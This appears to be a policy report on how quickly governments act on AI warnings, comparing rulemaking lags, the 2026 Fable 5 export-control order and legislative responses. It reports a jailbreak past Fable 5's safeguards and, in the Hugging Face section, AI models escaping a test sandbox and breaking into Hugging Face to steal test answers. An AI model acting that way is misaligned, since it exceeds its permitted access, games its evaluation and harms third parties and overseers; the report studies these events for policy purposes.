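US agencies can issue a rule without first asking for comments if they find "good cause", meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress can also exempt them. The Small Business Administration used such an exemption to issue its first rule on pandemic loans six days after the CARES Act became law. This was an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency collects comments.

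GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major rules of this kind from January 2013 to January 2025, about a tenth of all major rules in that period. Agencies invited comments on all but one. They would normally respond to comments in a later final rule, but 64 of the 116 rules had none, so many "interim" rules stay in place. Agencies also did less analysis when rushed. They reported the economic effects of only a third of the 55 pandemic relief rules, compared with 93 percent of the interim rules issued before and after the public health emergency.

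OSHA has its own emergency procedure but did not use it between 1983 and 2012 because it found the legally required evidence difficult to compile (*GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2012). In November 2021, it used the procedure to require vaccination or testing at large employers. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in January 2022 and OSHA withdrew it, according to GAO testimony on the website of the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. Issuing the rule quickly may therefore have achieved little.

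One of the EU's two main fast routes is the urgent procedure, in which the European Parliament still votes but shortens or skips committee work. Parliament used it for 61 files in the 2019–2024 term, mostly on Brexit, the pandemic and Ukraine, and those that passed at first reading took an average of 1.7 months. Parliament considers the procedure suitable for uncontroversial files, and in 2024 it tightened the rules so that the Commission and the Council must justify their requests for urgency in detail.

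The other route is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt economic measures without Parliament in exceptional circumstances, on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission made 14 such proposals between 2020 and 2023, after only a handful in the previous decade. Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the measures must be temporary. One view is that the Council may create a permanent framework if the framework's emergency powers apply only when stated conditions arise.

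Leaving out Parliament doesn't always save much time. The Commission proposed SAFE, a programme of defence loans, on 19 March 2025 under Article 122, which lets the Council act without Parliament's approval. The Council adopted it 69 days later. In 2023, an EU law to speed up ammunition production went from proposal to signature in 78 days, including two trilogues and a vote in Parliament. The comparison is rough because SAFE involved far more money, and the Council has used Article 122 much faster, taking 16 days for its gas-saving rules in 2022. Parliament announced in August 2025 that it was challenging SAFE's legal basis in court, according to a parliamentary question by Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025). The case was still undecided in May 2026, when Eunews (2026) reported that Parliament had asked the court to keep the programme's effects in place even if Parliament won.

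### Useful delay and queueing

Consultation can be worth the delay because it reaches people who know things the agency doesn't. GAO's 2012 review found that agencies frequently changed rules they had issued without notice after receiving comments. Without those comments, mistakes in the rules might have stayed in force. Court challenges protect people from officials who exceed their powers, but an agency that expects a challenge spends longer assembling evidence, even if nobody sues. Some of that evidence improves the rule and some only helps defend it in court, and the overall figures do not separate the two.

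Political deadlock is harder to classify. Ministers blocked an EU directive on women on company boards for ten years. Little useful work may have happened in that time, but the delay came from elected governments using their right to refuse a law, so faster administration would not have ended it.

Other delays occur because work has to wait its turn. GAO found that when OSHA concentrated on one standard, it shifted attention away from several others. OSHA began work on an infectious disease standard in 2010 and had not finished it when Covid-19 arrived ten years later. The AI Act also had to wait. It took 236 days to go from a political deal to entry into force, while the Digital Omnibus took 81 days for the same steps. The Omnibus was shorter and took effect three days after publication instead of twenty, but the difference suggests that the EU could have saved several months on the Act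 without cutting debate.

A government preparing for an AI warning could do the consultation and much of the waiting beforehand, by taking comments on a draft order and commissioning the technical standards it depends on. Court review is harder to do early because judges are often reluctant to rule on a measure that does not yet affect anyone. A prepared order might therefore face its first serious legal test in the same week as the emergency.

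## How quickly have governments acted on AI warnings so far?

The quickest government response to a warning about a frontier model took about a day. On the evening of 11 June 2026, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on a new model from the AI developer Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. the next day, the public could no longer use the model. Legislatures have been far slower. In July, members of Congress introduced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, but no federal law had followed by early December.

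### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to only a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software against attack. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it was important that Fable 5's safeguards worked.

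The times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source at the company told Axios about the 1 p.m. call.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about its researchers' report |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success |
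| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

If the 1 p.m. call counts as official acceptance, the recognition lag was well under a day, the decision lag was a little over four hours, and the implementation lag was between four and five hours. Some of the recognition lag may belong to the decision lag, because officials were already pressing the company that morning.

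Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Americans could legally have kept using them, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order could work within hours because customers used the models over the internet and had no copies of their own.

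### How good was the evidence?

The administration feared that anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. An official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because no other company's model had reached Mythos's level.

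Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem, and other sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. The order, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. A source familiar with the calls that Friday said Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns, but a source close to the company said that officials gave no details and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

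Anthropic objected that the order did not explain the danger. It had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe models, but did not object to the government having that power.

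Many outside specialists agreed with Anthropic about the evidence. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the research, told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help software defenders need every day. Dozens of specialists made similar points in an open letter and noted that the order left out an OpenAI model with comparable abilities.

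Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including some much older ones, could do the same.

The published evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the retest, gave Moussouris the research and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak had given access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with either the retest or Moussouris's reading.

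Officials could have run a similar comparison before issuing the order by giving the same task to a few models already on sale and checking whether Fable 5 did any better. This need not have taken long, since Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already found other models with the same ability. The Commerce Department also has its own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A pre-committed response could have made the comparison a required step, like the single rerun in the hypothetical case of the self-copying model. In June the government had the legal authority to act but no published trigger, and Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action.

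The order may also have had other motives. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. If hostility explains the speed, the case is a poor guide to how fast the government would act against another developer. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which is some evidence against hostility as the explanation, though that was only a request.

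### Lifting the controls

The government took much longer to reverse the order than to issue it. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group had more than 100 members, including federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

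*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

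Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It was already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which could eventually provide the trigger that was missing in June.

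The order was not clearly a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's sense, because the jailbreak was real and Anthropic changed its product in response. The harm the jailbreak could have done seems to have been small. Critics of the process included people who favour regulation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear and consistent rules. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

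### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, including a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions removed. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

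Hugging Face, rather than a government, stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. The earliest warning may have come well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble in advance, but officials could not have acted on them unless someone told them. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

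Much of the activity in Congress after 21 July concerned frontier AI in general, and some of it had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI models | No |
| 10 September | Senators from both parties are reportedly close to introducing a safety bill | No |
| 29 September | One senator's objection stops another safety bill; Trump and technology executives sign a commitment | No |
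| 7 October | Senator Maria Cantwell publishes principles for a federal law | No |
| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of a safety bill | No |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the July bill, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes. They had probably done much of the drafting before OpenAI's announcement. Another bipartisan pair, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had released a broader draft on 4 June, before either of that summer's incidents, according to Semafor. Congress therefore had texts to work from, but its members did not agree on them.

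Congress also had little time. Duball (2026) reported that on 21 July the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, and an election was due in November. By mid-September, none of the several safety bills had enough support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). One of the main disputes was whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

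The Senate talks seemed more promising at first. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune might introduce a bill as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026) cites sources who said the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had largely motivated the bill, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have been the senators' main reason. Coxon had left partly because colleagues sincerely believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

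On 14 September Trump said that existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which suggested he might veto a bill, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On social media he called the alarm about AI a "hoax". By 29 September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

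The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave the Commerce Department too much power and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Hours later the White House released a commitment, signed by the president and technology executives, that left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes these events. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. His statement was almost an if-then commitment, but it came from only one senator and did not define a catastrophe.

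On 19 November, the sponsors of the newest House proposal were still seeking advice on its text. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules". By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's statement, the attack had led to no binding federal rule. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

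The recognition lag in this case has no clear end. Lieu and Moran accepted the danger within days, but the president was dismissing it eight weeks later. Measuring a single lag for "the government" assumes that its branches agree on whether there is a problem. When they don't, it makes more sense to date acceptance separately for each body that must consent to the response.

### Slower cases in Europe, California and Britain

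At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. European Union legislators responded by banning AI systems that make such images without consent or make child sexual abuse material. They put the ban in the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed parts of the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

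The ban began to apply about eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for EU legislation. Legislators could use a bill that the Commission had already proposed for other reasons and that had a firm deadline. More than four of the eleven months passed after the law entered into force, while companies prepared. The delay is much longer when measured from an earlier warning. An app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude pictures of women in June 2019, seven and a half years before the ban applied, and the original AI Act of 2024 did not prohibit such apps.

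Existing powers allowed some governments to act sooner. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, about two weeks after the images began to spread. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms, but the investigation did not itself stop the images.

California needed two attempts to regulate frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it that summer, after the experts had reported. The new bill relied more on making companies disclose their safety practices and faced less opposition from industry. Newsom signed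 it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The whole process took almost 23 months, and the veto accounts for fifteen of them. The delay was partly useful, because the experts' report helped shape a bill that the governor would sign. Recognition lag can't be measured here because SB 1047 responded to forecasts of harm, not to a particular incident. By 10 February 2026, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing a programming model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes this.

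Britain acknowledged the risk early, hosting the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and setting up a government institute to test frontier models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the plan in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its programme. Ministers later spoke of a law within about a year, then put it off in favour of a broader bill.

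Britain's decision lag is still growing, although its recognition lag was short. In October 2026, almost 27 months after that speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in the article considers this an overstatement, because a developer who copies material without permission risks being sued but is not forbidden to train a model.

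### Executive and legislative speed

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak and other privacy concerns. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes.

| Warning and responding body | Clock starts | Binding measure in effect | Time taken |
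|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive bodies** | | | |
| Fable 5 jailbreak: US Commerce Department | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | About 1 day |
| ChatGPT data leak: Italian privacy regulator | 20 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 | 11 days |
| Grok images: Indonesian government | End of December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Hugging Face attack: US administration | 21 July 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | Over 4 months so far |
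| **Legislatures** | | | |
| Grok images: EU | End of December 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |
| Forecasts of severe harm: California | February 2024 (SB 1047) | 1 January 2026 (SB 53) | Almost 23 months |
| Forecasts of severe harm: UK | July 2024 (King's Speech) | None by October 2026 | Almost 27 months so far |
| Hugging Face attack: US Congress | 21 July 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | Over 4 months so far |

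The executive bodies that acted did so within two weeks, while the faster of the two completed laws took eleven months. But each of the three executive orders restricted one company's product, and the authorities relaxed or lifted each order within about a month. The two laws cover many companies and have no planned end. Grok is the only case in the table where an executive body and a legislature acted on the same warning, and they were in different countries.

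Eight hand-picked entries about six warnings cannot give a reliable average for either branch. The table probably also makes executives look too fast, because an order that shuts down a famous product makes the news and a decision to do nothing usually does not. The Hugging Face attack is the only entry in which an executive issued no binding order. Breese mentions reports of AI agents conducting cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A full record would need to include how governments responded to each of those reports and to the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

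## Does a crisis produce better rules, or only faster ones?

Senator Schatz's suggestion that the Senate return to Washington after a "catastrophic event" fits a common belief that governments will adopt serious AI rules only after a visible disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this belief to binding international rules. They argue that the United States and China currently gain too much from competing to accept limits, so rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. *Warning shots*, an essay on an online forum, extends the claim to institutions in general, citing Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to found NASA within a year.

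The claim that new rules require a disaster is too strong for national laws. California and the European Union both adopted duties for developers of frontier models without a disaster, and the NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines before anyone was harmed. There is more support for the weaker claim that a disaster makes new rules more likely and faster, but that claim does not address whether the rules are good.

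### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in the 1980s, after about 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely separate streams. In the first, officials notice problems. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years and with no crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when the three come together, for instance when an accident draws attention to a problem, someone already has a proposal for solving it, and the government is willing to adopt that proposal. The window usually closes soon, because people lose interest or officials feel they have done enough.

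If Kingdon is right, a crisis mostly helps proposals that already exist. Kefauver's drug bill, for example, began as a response to high drug prices but passed because of thalidomide.

Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do, which makes it hard to play down. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings to measure attention. For most disasters, more damage and more news coverage went with more attention to the problems the disaster revealed, according to *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile of the researcher's work.

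The effect also depended on who was ready to use the event. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland reports that the statistical model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, because earthquakes involved more politics. Seismologists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after each earthquake. No comparable group existed for hurricanes at the time, and Congress mostly discussed relief for victims.

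Congress may be interested enough in a problem to hold a hearing and still pass a bad law. Focusing events most clearly affect how quickly laws pass. Congress had debated oil-spill legislation since the 1970s, and it passed such a law within seventeen months of the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989.

### Chatham House's three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that led to different kinds of response.

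| Crisis | Main bodies already in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Stricter bank rules in most large economies |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre | Reform in Britain, hardly any new international rules |
| COVID-19 pandemic | World Health Organization (WHO), with no power to enforce | Separate national responses and a weak treaty |

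They consider the financial crisis the most productive. Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks, partly under existing powers and partly under new laws, such as the October 2008 act of Congress that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Governments then agreed on stricter capital requirements, known as Basel III. Under one of the new rules, regulators score the world's largest banks, and a score that passes a set threshold automatically triggers closer supervision and a requirement to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too. The crisis also sped up agreement more than implementation. Britain, for example, will apply most of the last Basel III rules only from January 2027.

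WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

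COVID-19 was by far the largest of the three crises, with an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths. Yet the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2025 has no binding commitments on fair access to vaccines or on paying for preparedness. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a WHO that was already weak.

They identify four factors in these cases. The first is framing, meaning whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a shared threat. Second, someone must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept that authority as legitimate. Third, legal powers, forums or procedures must exist to put a decision into effect. Fourth, the main parties need enough common interest to keep the reforms going after the crisis. They conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely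 create them from scratch".

Three cases can't show how much each factor matters, particularly when the authors know how each case ended. Later in the paper, they also attribute the success of 2008 to four somewhat different factors: harm that fell on all the major economies, institutions that already existed, a clear understanding of the causes, and concentrated authority. Existing institutions are on both lists and also helped in the Chernobyl case, so that factor has the best support. But the WHO was more than seventy years old when COVID-19 appeared, so an institution apparently also needs real powers.

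The Fable 5 order, which came three months after the paper, fits this conclusion. The Commerce Department could act within a day because export controls already existed. No comparable power was ready for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the president and Congress disagreed about how serious the danger was.

### Will a warning be enough?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues from the response to COVID-19 that warnings about AI would probably change little. Soares thought the pandemic should have made it easy to stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more transmissible in order to study them, because governments fund much of it and few people have a stake in it. Yet the funding continued. AI has far stronger commercial backing and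 its dangers are more abstract, so Soares infers that coordination on AI would be much harder.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, add that warnings tend to arrive in their least alarming form, such as an escape attempt in a contrived laboratory test. By the time a more capable model tries something similar, people are used to the idea. They also expect people to draw the wrong lessons. A disaster caused by an AI system weak enough to stop may seem to have little to do with the danger from much stronger ones. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that a smarter model would have spotted the trick.

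Some replies to Soares objected to generalizing from a single case. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and asked for examples. Others suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the bans on chemical weapons and CFCs. These examples may not apply well to AI. One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them".

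Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had never counted on governments and hoped that a warning would change how AI companies behave. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, roughly estimated a 75 percent chance of a significant warning, 50 percent that people concerned about AI risk would have a good plan for it, 35 percent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 percent that the plan would make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.7 percent, which Lifland thought was high for a single way of reducing AI risk. Of the four estimates, preparation could raise the middle two.

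Soares was largely right about pandemic prevention, though the record has improved slightly. About $30 billion for preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending plan. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered limits on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but there is still no international ban. Governments acted much faster on the immediate harm than on the risk of another pandemic, much as Congress had discussed relief after hurricanes. Congress passed the CARES Act in days, and vaccines reached the public within a year.

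Unlike COVID-19, an AI warning may involve no victims. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an event must come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people in order to change minds. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and surprised most people, but nobody died. Expert disagreement can also prevent a warning from leading to action, according to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, and in June experts disagreed with the government about Fable 5. *Preparing for a warning shot* replies to the sceptics that warnings before a catastrophe now look more likely than early AI safety writers assumed, and that hardly anyone is preparing for ambiguous ones.

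### Opinion and votes after the summer of 2026

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that attention to AI grew much more than support for regulating it. In October, 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60 percent the previous December, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A majority therefore already wanted more regulation before either of that summer's incidents. Over the same period, the share who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled.

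| Survey | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

Attention rose after the incidents, as Birkland's work would predict, but the timing doesn't show that the incidents caused the increase. Most of it came after August. By then people had also heard about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the arguments in Congress, and an election campaign was under way. Even in October, 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, nearly three times as many as chose AI.

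Other polls broadly agree. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view, and that about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

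People who agree that AI should be regulated also disagree over who should do it. In MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they trusted most with the task, 48 percent picked independent experts and only 33 percent picked a new federal agency. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a bill's sponsors could not assume that everyone who wants regulation would support their version.

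In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Candidates had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The new Congress could therefore respond to voters' concerns about AI without doing anything about escaped agents or jailbreaks.

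The lack of a federal law by 5 December is consistent with Soares's pessimism but is not yet strong evidence for it. Only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's admission, whereas Congress took seventeen months to act on the Exxon Valdez spill and almost two years to reform bank regulation after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Hubinger's hope also has some support. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, though the companies are still competing.

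### Laws made in haste

A law written just after a disaster may fit that disaster too closely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism and moved its disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. According to Birkland's profile, this shift contributed to the loss of disaster-management capacity that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005. An AI law written in June 2026 might have concentrated on jailbreaks. Such a law would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because OpenAI itself had removed some of its models' restrictions for a test.

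A proposal prepared in advance may not suit the crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 2001 attacks, then used the attacks to justify doing so, though Iraq had little to do with them. They hope that officials who already worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could use a minor AI disaster to ban its development. Anyone who thinks such a ban is unnecessary would see this as the same mistake.

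Hasty measures can also outlast the emergency. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Most of Britain's emergency coronavirus powers did expire after two years, but by then the worst of the pandemic was over, while the threat of terrorism had no obvious end. The risk from AI may not have an obvious end either, so legislators could easily end up renewing an emergency AI law as a matter of routine, even if it had an expiry date.

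Some laws passed in a crisis deserve to last. The law that Congress passed after thalidomide still requires American drug companies to prove that new medicines work.

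## What does a delay cost when AI is improving quickly?

Congress took seventeen months to respond to the Exxon Valdez spill, and oil tankers hardly changed in that time. A government that takes as long to respond to an AI warning will probably be regulating far more capable models than the one that prompted the warning.

If a capability doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the capability doubles L/d times in the meantime, growing by a factor of 2^(L/d). Over an eighteen-month delay, roughly the decision lag in the hypothetical case of the self-copying model, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 6-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Cutting the doubling time by less than half almost quadruples the growth factor because the doubling time is in the exponent.

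### METR's doubling time

The best-known estimate of such a doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

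In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a person, had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this trend held, it would double five times in eighteen months, so a government that took that long to make a law would start when models could do one-week tasks and finish when they could do 32-week tasks.

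| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (invented case, prepared) | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold | 32-fold |
| 34 months (invented case, unprepared) | 29-fold | 360-fold | 700-fold |

At the latest rate, each month saved reduces the final figure by about 18 percent, whether the government saves it in recognising the problem, deciding what to do or carrying out the decision.

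The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. Over eighteen months, though, changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 percent in either direction turns 32-fold growth into anything from 23-fold to 47-fold. The trend could also slow down or speed up, so the bottom row of the table is much more speculative than the top one.

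### Why capability is not the same as danger

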